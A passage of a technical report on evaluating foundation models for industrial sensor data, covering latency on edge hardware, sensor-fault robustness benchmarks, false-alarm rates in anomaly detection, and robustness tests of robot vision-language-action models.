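*TimeSqueeze* (Ankireddy, Seleznev and colleagues, 2026) uses short patches where the signal changes quickly and long ones where it is smooth, which gave better forecasts than fixed patches. Developers can also convert a signal into a chart of its frequencies over time, or have a model learn a dictionary of typical signal shapes. *A Systematic Evaluation of Sample-Level Tokenization Strategies for MEG Foundation Models* (2026) warns that errors from such dictionaries can harm tasks that need precise timing, including anomaly detection.

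A language model usually receives sensor readings as text. Its tokeniser may split "180.4" into several pieces, none of which directly represents the size of the number.

### Recordings that last for hours

Han, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Foundation Models for Online Complex Event Detection in CPS-IoT* that a sensor taking 100 readings a second produces 2.88 million in an eight-hour shift. The models in Pichler's comparison were trained on histories of 2,048 to 16,256 readings. A history of 8,192 readings covers more than two hours at one reading per second, but only 82 seconds at 100 per second.

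On ten forecasting tasks with very long series, none of the nine models became more accurate on average when given a longer history than it had trained on, and eight became less accurate. Some did worse than a simple forecast that repeats the last season's values.

A long history can also slow a model down. Some models recalculate everything whenever new data arrive. Others store their intermediate results, which is much faster, but the store grows with the history until the memory is full. A third design keeps a summary of fixed size. TiRex-2, which uses this design, needed about 120 milliseconds per update on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, whether the history was short or a million readings long. It was the only model in the comparison that kept its accuracy on the full history. Podest and several colleagues developed both TiRex-2 and the comparison, so an independent repeat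 would be valuable.

A plant can also keep only a recent window of readings, which limits the time and memory the model needs. The model then has no information about earlier events. For a slow fault, such as a cooling pipe that clogs over several weeks, engineers would have to supply the longer trend separately, for example as daily averages.

### Four experiments by Baris and colleagues

Baris and colleagues tested how well foundation models from 2024 handled sensor data. They found some failures in the models and others in the surrounding software. The difference matters because a plant can often fix its own software but can rarely fix a supplier's model.

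**Heart signals on a phone.** The researchers ran several models on a Google Pixel 8 Pro to fill gaps in heart signals and forecast them. The signals were electrical (ECG) and optical (PPG), each with 50 readings a second. They compared these models with ARIMA, a classical method that predicts each value from recent values and its recent prediction errors. The figures below are for an ARIMA model fitted in advance, the larger MOMENT model and the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 3.2.

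| | ARIMA | MOMENT-L | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, filling gaps in ECG | 0.1195 | 0.1030 | 1.9052 |
| Error, extending ECG | 0.1235 | 0.1134 | 3.3038 |
| Error, filling gaps in PPG | 0.0077 | 0.0050 | 4.0773 |
| Error, extending PPG | 0.0078 | 0.0061 | 6.1396 |
| Time for the first answer, including loading | 2.0 ms | 2,359 ms | 9,968 ms |
| Time for later answers | 1.6 ms | 618 ms | 7,642 ms |
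| Memory | 0.74 MB | 1,208 MB | 1,663 MB |

MOMENT-L's errors were 8% to 35% lower than the ARIMA model's, but it took nearly 400 times as long per answer and used about 1,600 times as much memory. Thirty-one new readings arrived while it calculated one answer. A smaller version of MOMENT took 73 milliseconds but was less accurate than the ARIMA model on three of the four tasks.

Llama's errors were between 16 and almost 800 times ARIMA's. The other models handled the same signals well, so this failure comes mainly from the model itself and the choice to give it raw numbers. MOMENT-L is slow because it is poorly matched to the device. Whether the delay matters depends on how soon the loop needs an answer, and a doctor reviewing yesterday's recording would hardly notice it.

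**Vehicles passing several sensors.** The second experiment tested whether a model could learn about the physical world behind the signals. The team placed six Raspberry Pi computers along vehicle routes to record sound and ground vibration. During training, the model had to reconstruct hidden parts of the recordings using data from other sensors and the sensors' relative positions. It then identified and located passing vehicles more accurately than the earlier training methods in the comparison. This suggests that some problems with sensor placement come from training methods rather than from foundation models themselves.

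**Events that unfold over minutes.** In the third experiment, language models had to detect breaches of hygiene rules, such as eating without washing one's hands first. The input was a list of 60 activities, one for every five seconds of a five-minute period. The activity labels were perfect, so sensor noise could not affect the results. At each step, the model had to say whether a breach had just occurred.

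OpenAI's GPT-4o often recognised which events had happened. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false alarms, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. But only 12% of its answers contained exactly 60 labels. Among those, the F1 score for naming the right event at the right step was 0.25. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised these figures only to 16% and 0.30.

Han and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, gave the right number of labels in 44% of cases when it had examples, and its score for exact timing was 0.50. Typical answers contained 55 to 65 labels.

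Answers of the wrong length are partly a pipeline problem, since a program could ask for one label at a time or reject any answer that is too long or too short. The poor timing in answers of the right length is a failure of the model. A plant would not need a language model for this task, though, because the researchers generated the correct answers with a simple program that followed the written rules.

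Real sensor data are harder because the activity labels contain errors. With these data, a rule-based program did well on short recordings but lost accuracy on longer ones as the errors accumulated. Mamba, a type of neural network that carries forward a compact summary of earlier input, did best on longer recordings, though its performance also fell.

**Questions about a building.** The fourth experiment used a database with more than 61,000 entries for a real building's rooms, meters and other equipment. To calculate energy use per unit of floor area, the researchers needed the building's area and the identifier of its electricity data. They phrased the request in ten ways. A search program selected part of the database, and a language model wrote the query. Only three phrasings worked, and the results were the same with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger relative of the phone model.

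The question "What is the value of the area of this building?" succeeded, but "What is the area of this building?" failed. When someone asked for the building's energy consumption, the search returned entries for energy sensors and energy zones but missed the electricity meter, which held the data. Once the researchers gave GPT-4o the relevant part of the database, it wrote correct queries for all ten phrasings. The main fault was therefore in the search, so a better language model would not have fixed it. In a plant, however, software would have to find the relevant part automatically, and operators may not know the names the database uses.

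### What sensor models need

From this work, Baris and colleagues derive seven needs:

- **Different sensor setups.** The model should handle positions and settings that it did not meet in training, either by inferring them or by reading a description.
- **Different tasks.** Most sensor models forecast, fill gaps or classify. Few can also plan, reason about events or control equipment.
- **Suitable tokens.** These should preserve meaningful events, perhaps by marking changes of state instead of cutting the signal into equal pieces.
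- **Long, continuous streams.** The model should remember important old events and combine sensors whose readings do not line up in time.
- **Human knowledge.** Engineers should be able to add physical laws and operating limits as explicit rules.
- **A language channel.** Text can tell the model about its task, the sensors and current conditions.
- **Shared use of hardware.** Several applications on a device should share one model, because each cannot afford its own copy.

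HALO and TiRex-2 show progress on sensor descriptions and long streams. The list leaves out a guaranteed response time, which a model in a control loop needs.

### What has changed with current models

Recent tests still show weaknesses in how language models read raw signals, although the models have improved greatly since GPT-4o. *FactoryBench* gave six models recordings from robot arms and asked about the machine's current state. On a scale where guessing scores 0%, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 11.8%. A simple statistical baseline scored 4.3%, and four of the six models scored lower.

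The questions were answerable. On a small sample, a robotics expert with ordinary software scored 96% and the best model scored 71%, without correction for guessing.

The researchers also applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of one of the models. The classifier could often tell whether a fault was present, even though the model's own answers were worse than chance, so the information was in the model but wasn't reflected in its answers. The type of fault was barely recoverable from the internal activity. A better prompt or a small added classifier might help with detecting faults, but identifying their type probably requires a different model or better input.

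Software tools helped with some questions and hurt with others, making no clear difference overall. When an agent built on GPT-5.1 could run calculations, its score rose by about 20 percentage points on the state questions where it did so. When it delegated forecasts to a time-series model, its score on hypothetical questions fell by 10.5 points, largely because it copied the forecast without checking it. Other models also had mixed results in *TimeSage-MT* (2026), a test of data analysis over several rounds of questions, where they scored 72 to 79 for correct code but only 15 to 18 for accurate numbers.

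Current models do better when conventional software prepares the data. In October 2026, Kim tested seven of them, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a simulated chemical plant. The models received a statistical summary of 52 measurements and chose among six conditions. They were right in 64.7% of cases on average, compared with about 17% for guessing.

A logistic regression, a simple statistical model trained on labelled data from the same plant, was right in 83.3% of cases. When Kim added its diagnosis to the prompt, the language models' accuracy rose to 77.4%, still below that of the regression alone. Their main mistake was rejecting correct diagnoses. In the 295 cases where only the regression was right, they kept a wrong answer 140 times. More reasoning made the language models more accurate without the regression's diagnosis, but did not clearly close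 the gap with the regression.

The regression had an advantage in this comparison because it had labelled examples and the language models did not. A new plant without such examples might still benefit from a language model. A plant with a good diagnostic program should test that program with and without a language model, as Kim recommends, since adding one can make the result worse.

A correct answer is also weak evidence that a model read the signal correctly. *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?* (2026) checked the written explanations of two specialised models and found that their statements about the numbers only partly matched the data. Engineers should therefore have a program recalculate the number in any claim a model makes, such as "the temperature rose by 12 degrees".

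### Average and worst-case response times

Latency is the time between an input and the response to it. Average latency can be low even when some responses are dangerously late. Suppose a robot needs a command every 10 milliseconds, and its controller takes 6 milliseconds on average, but one calculation in a thousand takes 30. At 100 commands a second, the controller misses a deadline about every ten seconds.

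For a safety function, a late response counts as a failure. In the reactor example, the decision logic may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, so at least 99.9% of its decisions would have to arrive in time, even if all of them were correct. The median response time is not enough to check this, because it doesn't limit how long the slower half of responses can take.

Worst-case latency is the longest time a response can take. Engineers can often calculate it for a short control program on a dedicated processor. For a large model that shares a processor with other software, they can usually only time many responses, and a later one may take longer than any they timed.

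The time a model has to answer varies greatly between control loops. The robot figures below come from *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of foundation models that run on robots and other devices.

| Loop | Time between updates |
|---|---|
| Fast robot control, 100 to 500 times a second | 2 to 10 ms |
| Slower robot control, 50 to 100 times a second | 10 to 20 ms |
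| Temperature control in the example reactor | 1 second |
| New targets for Rosenthal's distillation column | 5 minutes |

MOMENT-L's 618 milliseconds would usually fit the reactor loop but not either robot loop. Llama's 7.6 seconds would fit only the last row.

### Compression, edge hardware and cloud links

Compressing a model, by storing each parameter with fewer bits or removing parameters that contribute little, can make it much faster. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model with 7 billion parameters, takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. It produces a movement as a series of tokens, and the processor has to read the parameters from memory again for each token.

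According to Grover and colleagues, the memory of edge devices (computers in or near the machine) delivers 25 to 204 gigabytes a second. Even on the fastest, the 14-gigabyte model needs at least 14 / 204 = 0.069 seconds per token, or almost half a second for a movement of seven tokens. At 4 bits per parameter, the model shrinks to 3.5 gigabytes and the minimum per movement falls to about 0.12 seconds, which is still too slow to produce a new movement for every cycle of the robot loops above.

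Other VLAs refine a whole movement in many passes and often produce only one or two movements a second on edge hardware. OneDP trains a model to produce the movement in a single pass, which raised the rate from about 1.5 to more than 60 a second. However, a compressed or retrained model can make different errors from the original, so engineers have to repeat the accuracy tests.

Even a compressed model can be slowed by the rest of the device. It shares memory with cameras and other sensors, and the survey cites robot models that slowed from about 30 calculations a second to between 6 and 12 under a realistic sensor load. A processor also slows down when it overheats, which can cut the rate of calculation by as much as 60%, and short tests on a cool device miss this effect.

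Moving to weaker hardware also slows some models more than others. When Pichler and colleagues moved their forecasting models from a server's graphics processor to the Raspberry Pi, two models became about 8 or 9 times slower and another more than 30 times slower. The largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, did not fit in the Pi's memory. The fastest models on a server may therefore not be the fastest on the plant's own controllers.

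Running the model on a cloud server avoids most limits on memory and heat but makes it depend on a network. Grover and colleagues give 30 to 80 milliseconds for a round trip over Wi-Fi 6, with occasional much longer delays when lost data must be resent. If the connection breaks, no answer arrives, so a cloud model cannot guarantee any deadline by itself. Developers therefore often use a large model on a server to plan the task and a small one on the robot to control its movement.

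### A latency budget for a robot arm

In this example, a robot arm should react to a new camera image within 100 milliseconds. It runs a compressed model that calculates 60 movements a second, and its camera takes 30 images a second. Most of the ranges in the time budget below come from Grover and colleagues. The model's bad case includes the full 60% slowdown from heat.

| Step | Usual case | Bad case |
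|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image | 17 ms | 33 ms |
| Queues in the software that passes messages | 0 ms | 40 ms |
| Moving data between processors | 4 ms | 15 ms |
| Calculating the movement | 17 ms | 42 ms |
| Interruptions by the operating system | 0 ms | 20 ms |
| **Total** | **38 ms** | **150 ms** |

The system responds well within the deadline in the usual case but misses it by 50 milliseconds in the bad case. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 4 centimetres before it reacts in the usual case and 15 in the bad one, and it then needs further distance to stop. A faster model alone would not meet the deadline in the bad case, because the response would still take 108 milliseconds even if the calculation took no time.

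If the model ran on a server and the calculation took the same time, the usual total would be 68 milliseconds. In the bad case, the server would save 25 milliseconds because it doesn't overheat, but the network could add 80, for a total of 205 milliseconds.

The five delays added up in the bad case often share a cause. A burst of data from one sensor can hold up the camera images, the message queues and the model together, and heat can slow both the model and the software around it. As with the reactor's layers of protection, engineers therefore cannot simply multiply the probabilities. If each delay occurred in one cycle out of a hundred, multiplying would give a rate of only one coincidence of all five in ten billion cycles, which could make the bad case seem too pessimistic.

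They can reduce the delays by giving control tasks priority in the operating system, reserving memory capacity for them and avoiding unnecessary copies of large images. They then need to measure the delay across the whole chain, from camera to motor, on the actual robot. The test should run with every sensor on and the processor at its normal working temperature, and should count how many responses miss the deadline. Pichler's figure of 120 milliseconds for TiRex-2 is a median from a test with artificial data. It is a good reason to try the model on a plant's controller, but it doesn't show how often an answer would come too late there.

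## Testing forecasting and monitoring models with faulty sensors and shifted data

A model that works correctly and on time with healthy sensors can still fail when a probe's reading freezes or the plant changes. Most published scores for forecasting models come from clean recordings, which contain few such problems. A company that wants to know how a model behaves with a broken probe therefore usually has to use fault injection, which means deliberately altering recorded sensor data and comparing the model's output on the original and altered data.

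### How to build a fault test

The test starts with a list of faults that can occur in the plant. Maintenance records are the best source because they show which sensors have failed and how. Published lists can add faults missing from those records. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) selected eight faults that earlier studies documented in real sensor systems. The table gives the strongest level of each fault, in standard deviations of the sensor's normal readings where applicable.

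| Fault | Effect on the readings | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A constant offset | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | The signal shrinks | To 25% of its size |
| Noise | Random errors | 1 standard deviation |
| Spike | One reading jumps | 7.5 standard deviations |
| Time stretch | Half the history runs too slowly | 5 times slower |
| Time compression | Half the history runs too fast | 10 times faster |
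| Stuck sensor | The last value repeats | Almost the whole history |
| Missing data | All sensors drop out and software repeats their last values | Half the history |

Engineers then inject each fault at several strengths, since two models that fail equally badly at the highest strength may start to fail at very different strengths. The model makes one forecast from the clean history and another from the altered one, and engineers compare both with what happened next. Because nothing else differs, any extra error in the second forecast comes from the fault.

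A simple baseline, commonly a forecast that the last reading will repeat, should go through the same test as the model. If a fault ruins both forecasts equally, the input may no longer contain enough information for an accurate one.

A test report should give the worst-case error as well as the average. Suppose a model's error grows by 10% under each of seven faults but becomes nine times as large when a probe freezes. The average across all eight faults is only about twice the error on clean data, which hides the dangerous fault.

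### TS-Fault: 21 models and four kinds of fault

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) applied this approach to 21 forecasting models. The researchers used the three foundation models, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, zero-shot and fitted the other 18 to the data. Four of the six datasets covered electricity transformers, one electricity use and one weather. Each model received 336 past readings and forecast the next 96.

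The benchmark has four fault modes:

- Time-warped shock: one series shows a spike, a short overload or a brief shift, and the affected stretch also moves or stretches in time.
- Dependency-fracture shock: several series that normally move together respond to an event with the wrong delay, strength or direction, although each looks plausible by itself.
- Regime-transition missingness: the trend, the repeating pattern and the noise all change within the history, and blocks of readings go missing around the change.
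- Cascading sensor-to-system failure: a sensor drifts, freezes, loses resolution or hits the end of its scale. The error then spreads to related series, which also start to lose readings.

Each mode has five difficulty levels. The benchmark contains 2,400 pairs of clean and faulted histories, 20 for each combination of dataset, mode and level.

The main measure is the robustness ratio:

r = mean squared error with faulted input / mean squared error with clean input

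A ratio of 1 means the faults made no difference, and Zhao and colleagues call a ratio of 10 or more a catastrophic failure. Because the errors are squared, a ratio of 100 means the forecasts are typically about ten times as far off. The overall ratios below are averages of each dataset's ratio, so dividing one column by the other gives a different number.

| Model | Clean error | Error with faults | Robustness ratio |
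|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS (fitted neural network) | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 |
| TimesFM (foundation model) | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 |
| iTransformer (fitted neural network) | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 |
| Chronos (foundation model) | 0.613 | 165.6 | 513 |
| GRU (fitted recurrent network) | 0.680 | 0.775 | 1.14 |
| Moirai (foundation model) | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 |
| LSTM (fitted recurrent network) | 0.733 | 0.780 | 1.07 |
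| Last reading repeated | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 |

The three foundation models had the three worst ratios. Zhao and colleagues describe all three as top-tier on clean data, but only TimesFM clearly was, with the second-lowest squared error and the lowest absolute error. Chronos ranked 11th and Moirai 13th by squared error.

The size of the errors depended heavily on the kind of fault. Neither type of shock raised any model's median error by more than 18%, and all 884 catastrophic failures came from the other two fault modes. Under regime-transition missingness, TimesFM's median error was more than 800 times its error on clean data.

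The models' ranking by accuracy on clean data closely matched their ranking under the two shocks, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.95, but had almost no relation to their ranking under the other two modes, where the correlations were 0.03 and 0.06.

### Why the ratios were so high

Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretraining strongly biases foundation models toward series that are smooth, repeat regularly and move together. In their account, when a fault breaks these patterns, the model cannot adapt and the bias amplifies the error. They call this mechanism plausible but did not test it.

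In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) ran TimesFM on data from a water treatment plant. The version they used forecasts each series separately, so it cannot use relationships between them. It also adapted quickly to abnormal behaviour, and its forecasts became accurate again once its window of 100 readings lay inside an anomaly.

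A simpler explanation is that the models followed their input. TS-Fault always scores forecasts against the future of the undisturbed series, so a model that continues a steep new trend in the altered history makes a huge error. A baseline that repeats the last reading has the same weakness, and the foundation models' errors with faults were only 18% to 28% higher than the baseline's. Their ratios were three to five times the baseline's largely because the formula divides by the error on clean data, which was smaller for the foundation models.

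Normalising each history by its own mean and standard deviation probably makes models more sensitive to sensor faults. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as the most common approach, but a fault that distorts those two numbers can distort the whole forecast. *Noise or Signal?* (2025) shows that outliers pull the mean far from its normal value but leave the median almost unchanged. When Windmann and colleagues added this kind of normalisation to four fitted models, sensor faults increased their errors by a larger factor on all four datasets. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because DLinear, a linear model that does not normally use this scaling, still had a ratio of 197 in TS-Fault.

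GRU and LSTM are different because their internal values have fixed limits, which restrict how far even an absurd reading can move the forecast. The same limits could prevent them from following a real change of that size.

Zhao and colleagues used synthetic faults modelled on documented failures, including the 2021 blackout in Texas. To disrupt the forecasts most, they placed each fault in the part of the history that a scoring program rated most important to the forecast. The comparison between models is reasonable, since all of them faced the same faults. But the ratios don't measure how often such faults occur, so an engineer cannot use them to calculate a probability of failure on demand.

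A bigger problem is that the benchmark leaves the future values unchanged. When the reactor's probe reads too low, the reactor really does get hotter, but a model that correctly forecast the rise would be scored as wrong. The two harmful modes therefore test whether a model can ignore a misleading history, not how well it forecasts after a real change.

### Would a range check or filter have caught the faults?

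A range check rejects readings outside limits that engineers set for the sensor. Zhao and colleagues did not test one, but the last-reading baseline gives a rough estimate of what a range check would have caught. The baseline uses only the final reading, so its extra error of 128 measures how far the faults moved that reading.

The clean errors suggest that the data had a standard deviation of about 1. The two shocks barely affected the baseline, so nearly all the extra error came from the other two modes, where it averaged about 256. The square root of 256 is 16, so the last reading was typically off by about 16 standard deviations. For a reactor temperature with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, that is an error of 80 degrees. A check with limits at five standard deviations would catch most errors of this size.

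At the mildest difficulty level, the same calculation gives about 5 standard deviations, so many of those faults could pass a range check. The check would probably have prevented the most extreme ratios but not every harmful forecast.

A median filter, which replaces each reading with the median of its neighbours, would have helped less. It removes isolated spikes, which did little damage in this benchmark, but not changes that last longer than about half the filter's window.

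Range checks also miss faults that produce plausible readings. On the water-plant data, Uray and colleagues list an F1 score of 0.231 for a detector that flagged readings outside the sensor's range, barely above the 0.218 for random guessing. A frozen probe's reading also usually stays within range. A few lines of code can flag a value that has not changed for an unusually long time, and comparison with a second probe can reveal slow drift.

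A check can detect bad input, but the plant still needs another source for the forecast or a controller that can work without one.

### Does the other sensor-fault benchmark agree?

Results from the benchmark by Windmann and colleagues, published in May 2026, partly agree but show much milder effects. The benchmark compared Chronos-2, a newer model than the Chronos in TS-Fault, with five fitted models and a simple baseline. The baseline repeated either the last reading or the last day, whichever worked better on clean data. The table shows how many times larger each model's squared error became under the fault that affected it most, averaged over all severities.

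| Dataset | Clean error, baseline | Clean error, Chronos-2 | Increase, Chronos-2 | Smallest increase, any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality in Beijing | 0.353 | 0.349 | 1.23 times | 1.15 times |
| Wind turbine | 0.389 | 0.401 | 1.16 times | 1.06 times |
| Electricity transformer | 0.634 | 0.496 | 1.45 times | 1.06 times |
| Road traffic | 1.270 | 0.602 | 1.91 times | 1.18 times |

Chronos-2 had the largest increase of the seven on the transformer and traffic data, which fits TS-Fault. On the other two datasets it had the second-smallest increase, but its forecasts on clean data were at best negligibly more accurate than repeating the last reading.

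Both studies used the same transformer data, on which the older Chronos had a ratio of 371 and Chronos-2 had a ratio of 1.45. The newer model may be better, but the faults were also very different. Windmann and colleagues placed faults at random positions, kept most of them small and usually altered no more than half the sensors. A robustness figure is therefore of little use without a description of the faults tested.

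How much faults increase the error also depends on the task. When the models had to forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, six hours ahead, every model's error grew by a factor of at least 5.6. The errors on clean data were tiny, so even with faults Chronos-2's error was only 0.112. Plant operators should decide how large an error they can accept, in degrees or kilowatts, and test models against that limit as well as the ratio of faulty to clean error.

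Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and selection of PatchTST, a fitted model, with three random seeds. Its error on clean air-quality data stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but the worst fault increased that error 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 times. A test on clean data would have missed the version most affected by faults, so engineers need to repeat the fault test each time they retrain a model.

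### Testing with shifted data

Distribution shift requires a different test because the values being forecast actually change. Engineers can keep recordings of some conditions out of the training data, such as the coldest winter, a new raw material or start-up, then test the model on them and report the error for each condition separately. It is harder to confirm that a condition is new to a foundation model, because developers often do not disclose all their training data.

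Data from a plant that was not in a model's training data is also shifted. *IND-Eval* (Haugland, Gulin and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 187 forecasting tasks from nine sources, including oil wells, a microgrid and a tablet press, without injecting faults. Overall, the models' errors were 71% to 78% as large as a seasonal baseline's. TimesFM-3 was the most accurate on seven of the nine sources.

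Scores depended more on the source than on the model, differing on average by 0.18 between sources but by only 0.05 between models on the same source. Chronos-2 did well overall, but its forecast ranges for the microgrid were only about 5% better than the baseline's, while those of the other two models were about 50% better. The microgrid's operator could not have learned this from an overall ranking.

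Real data problems do not always change how models rank. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) compared 15 models on district heating networks. Chronos-2 came first on the Munich data, and removing 24 days with suspicious measurements left the order of all 15 models unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday data quality, but the study looked for anomalies in the heat demand being forecast and did not simulate broken sensors.

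### Engines, pumps and buildings

Many plants want a model to detect equipment faults, which is a different task from forecasting despite them. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, Wen and Chen (August 2026) compared foundation models with small fitted models on three fault-detection tasks.

The first dataset contained simulated recordings of 100 jet engines running until they failed. A detector had to give higher scores to windows from the last 30 operating cycles than to earlier ones. The small fitted network learned to reconstruct 512 windows from healthy engines, and a large reconstruction error then indicated a problem. MOMENT did the same task without any training on the engine data.

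Wen and Chen measured the results with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The small network scored 0.96 and MOMENT scored 0.73. When they varied the definition of "near failure" between 15 and 40 cycles, the network scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and MOMENT scored between 0.70 and 0.77. MOMENT was also slower, and its file was about 10,000 times as large.

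A classical method also beat MOMENT at recognising faulty pumps by their sound, scoring 0.69 against 0.55. The fitted models had an advantage because they had seen normal data from the target equipment. But many plants have such data, and the engine network needed very little of it.

Foundation models did better with building energy. TimesFM had the lowest forecast error on 12 electricity meters, ahead of Chronos and two conventional models fitted to the meters. Its AUROC for detecting synthetic faults was only slightly higher, at 0.72 compared with 0.70 for the better conventional model. All the models had difficulty detecting frozen readings and delayed responses.

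Uray and colleagues found that a good forecasting model can be poor at detecting anomalies because it adapts to them. In the water-plant data, TimesFM's forecast error jumped only when an anomaly began or ended, and looked normal in between. A detector built on TimesFM's internal representations also did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.480 against 0.833 for a classical method that compares each reading with a fixed description of normal operation. Another study reports strong results with representations from Chronos, so this weakness may not apply to every foundation model.

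### Why AUROC flatters a detector of rare faults

AUROC does not account for how rare faults are, although rarer faults mean more false alarms for each real one. At the threshold Wen and Chen chose, the engine network caught about 82% of the high-risk windows and raised a false alarm in about 5% of the normal ones. Roughly 17% of all windows were high-risk, which is far more than in most plants, so the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce more false alarms per real one there.

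The following table applies the same two rates to 10,000 windows. The last row uses the reactor from earlier, which overheats for 50 minutes a year.

| Share of windows with a fault | Real alarms | False alarms | False alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (engine test) | 1,394 | 415 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 82 | 495 | 6 |
| 0.01% (reactor) | 0.8 | 500 | about 600 |

The AUROC is 0.96 in every row. With one window per minute, 10,000 windows last about a week, so the reactor's operators would get about 70 false alarms a day and would soon stop taking them seriously. Grouping consecutive alarms would reduce the number but not solve the problem. To have no more than one false alarm for each real one, the detector could misclassify only about 1 in 12,000 normal minutes.

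In the building test, where about 1% of readings were faulty, TimesFM's precision (the share of its alarms that were real) was 4.1%, or about 23 false alarms for each real one. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all thresholds. It was 0.90 for the engine network and 0.31 for MOMENT, a much wider gap than between their AUROC scores. In the building test, TimesFM had a lower AUPRC than the better conventional model (0.158 against 0.164), the reverse of their order by AUROC.

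AUPRC changes with the share of faults in the test data, so engineers should calculate it for the fault rate they expect in the plant. For operators, the most useful figures are the number of false alarms per week and the share of real faults the detector catches in time.

### Fine-tuning, input checks or a simpler model

If a foundation model fails these tests, a company can fine-tune it on data from the plant. This may improve accuracy, but *SWIFT* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can make Chronos-2 worse on some datasets. Accuracy on clean data also does not guarantee robustness, and neither fault benchmark tested a fine-tuned foundation model.

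Training on faulty data is a more direct remedy, but results so far are mixed. Windmann and colleagues trained their fitted models on simulated faults and tested them on different ones. This consistently helped on the traffic dataset, made almost no difference on the transformer dataset, and helped or hurt on the other two depending on the random seed. A plant that tries this should leave some kinds of fault out of the training data, so that it can test whether the benefit extends to them.

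Whichever model a plant uses, it should check the inputs for impossible values, frozen values, sudden jumps and disagreement between probes. These checks are inexpensive. Engineers should then repeat the fault test with the checks switched on to measure the harm done by the faults that still get through.

A simpler model is often the best choice for fault detection if the plant has recordings of normal operation. For the reactor, a small network trained on a few weeks of healthy data would be a sensible start, and a foundation model would have to detect the reactor's own faults better than that network while keeping false alarms at an acceptable number. A foundation model is easier to justify for forecasting, especially for new equipment with almost no history. It should at least beat a forecast that repeats the last reading or the last day, with both healthy and faulty sensors.

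## Testing robot and vehicle models under changed conditions

Engineers can test a forecasting model on altered recordings because its forecasts do not change later readings, but a robot's movements affect what its cameras and joint sensors record next. A test of a vision-language-action (VLA) model therefore has to let the model control a real or simulated robot for a whole task under the altered conditions. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-GAUGE*, point out that a test on fixed inputs shows only the model's immediate reaction, not how an early error spreads.

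### How a small error grows

VLAs produce movements in several ways. OpenVLA outputs them token by token, while its faster variant, OpenVLA-OFT, calculates a whole chunk of movements at once. π0, another widely used model, uses flow matching, which shifts random numbers in several steps towards a chunk that fits the images and the instruction.

These models learn mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations, which contain few mistakes. If a gripper drifts two centimetres to the left of a cup, the next image shows a position that rarely appears in the demonstrations. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, and the gripper may drift further.

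Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, cite a theoretical result that the errors of such models can grow with the square of the task's length. In a simple version, a model makes its first error with probability ε at each step, and every later step is then wrong as well. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is about

εT² / 2

With ε = 0.001, a task of 100 steps has about 5 wrong steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has about 20. A model that recovered immediately after each error would average 0.1 and 0.2 wrong steps. Real models fall somewhere in between, but π0 was very sensitive to noise added to its movements in Guo's simulations. Noise of 2.5% of the permitted range reduced its success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% it failed completely.

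### What a near-perfect score measures

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. Researchers usually use 40 of them, such as "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside". Developers train models on demonstrations of these tasks and then test them in very similar scenes, where many succeed more than 95% of the time.

A model can achieve this without understanding the task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success rate on one group of ten tasks hardly changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, its success rate fell to almost zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. If a factory operator tried to correct such a robot by changing its instruction, it might continue with the old job.

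Like the success rate from the Mercedes-Benz pilot, the score does not measure safety, because a program checks only whether the robot reached the goal.

### Camera position and starting pose

Fei and colleagues tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The models' average success rate on the original tasks was 91%. The table shows how many percentage points they lost.

| Change | Average loss | Smallest to largest loss |
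|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Noise or blur in the images | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Position of objects, or extra objects | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The researchers call these changes modest, which is fair for a camera tilted by 2 degrees but not for one moved 75 degrees around the scene. A factory can prevent much of the damage from the two worst changes by bolting the camera down, checking its position before each shift, and having a conventional program move the arm to a standard pose before the VLA takes over. This is much harder for a humanoid robot, because its cameras move with its body.

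A second camera on the robot's wrist also helps. Camera changes lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 37 points with a wrist camera and 79 without one. When the researchers blacked out the external camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs.

### Blocked views, wrong positions and late commands

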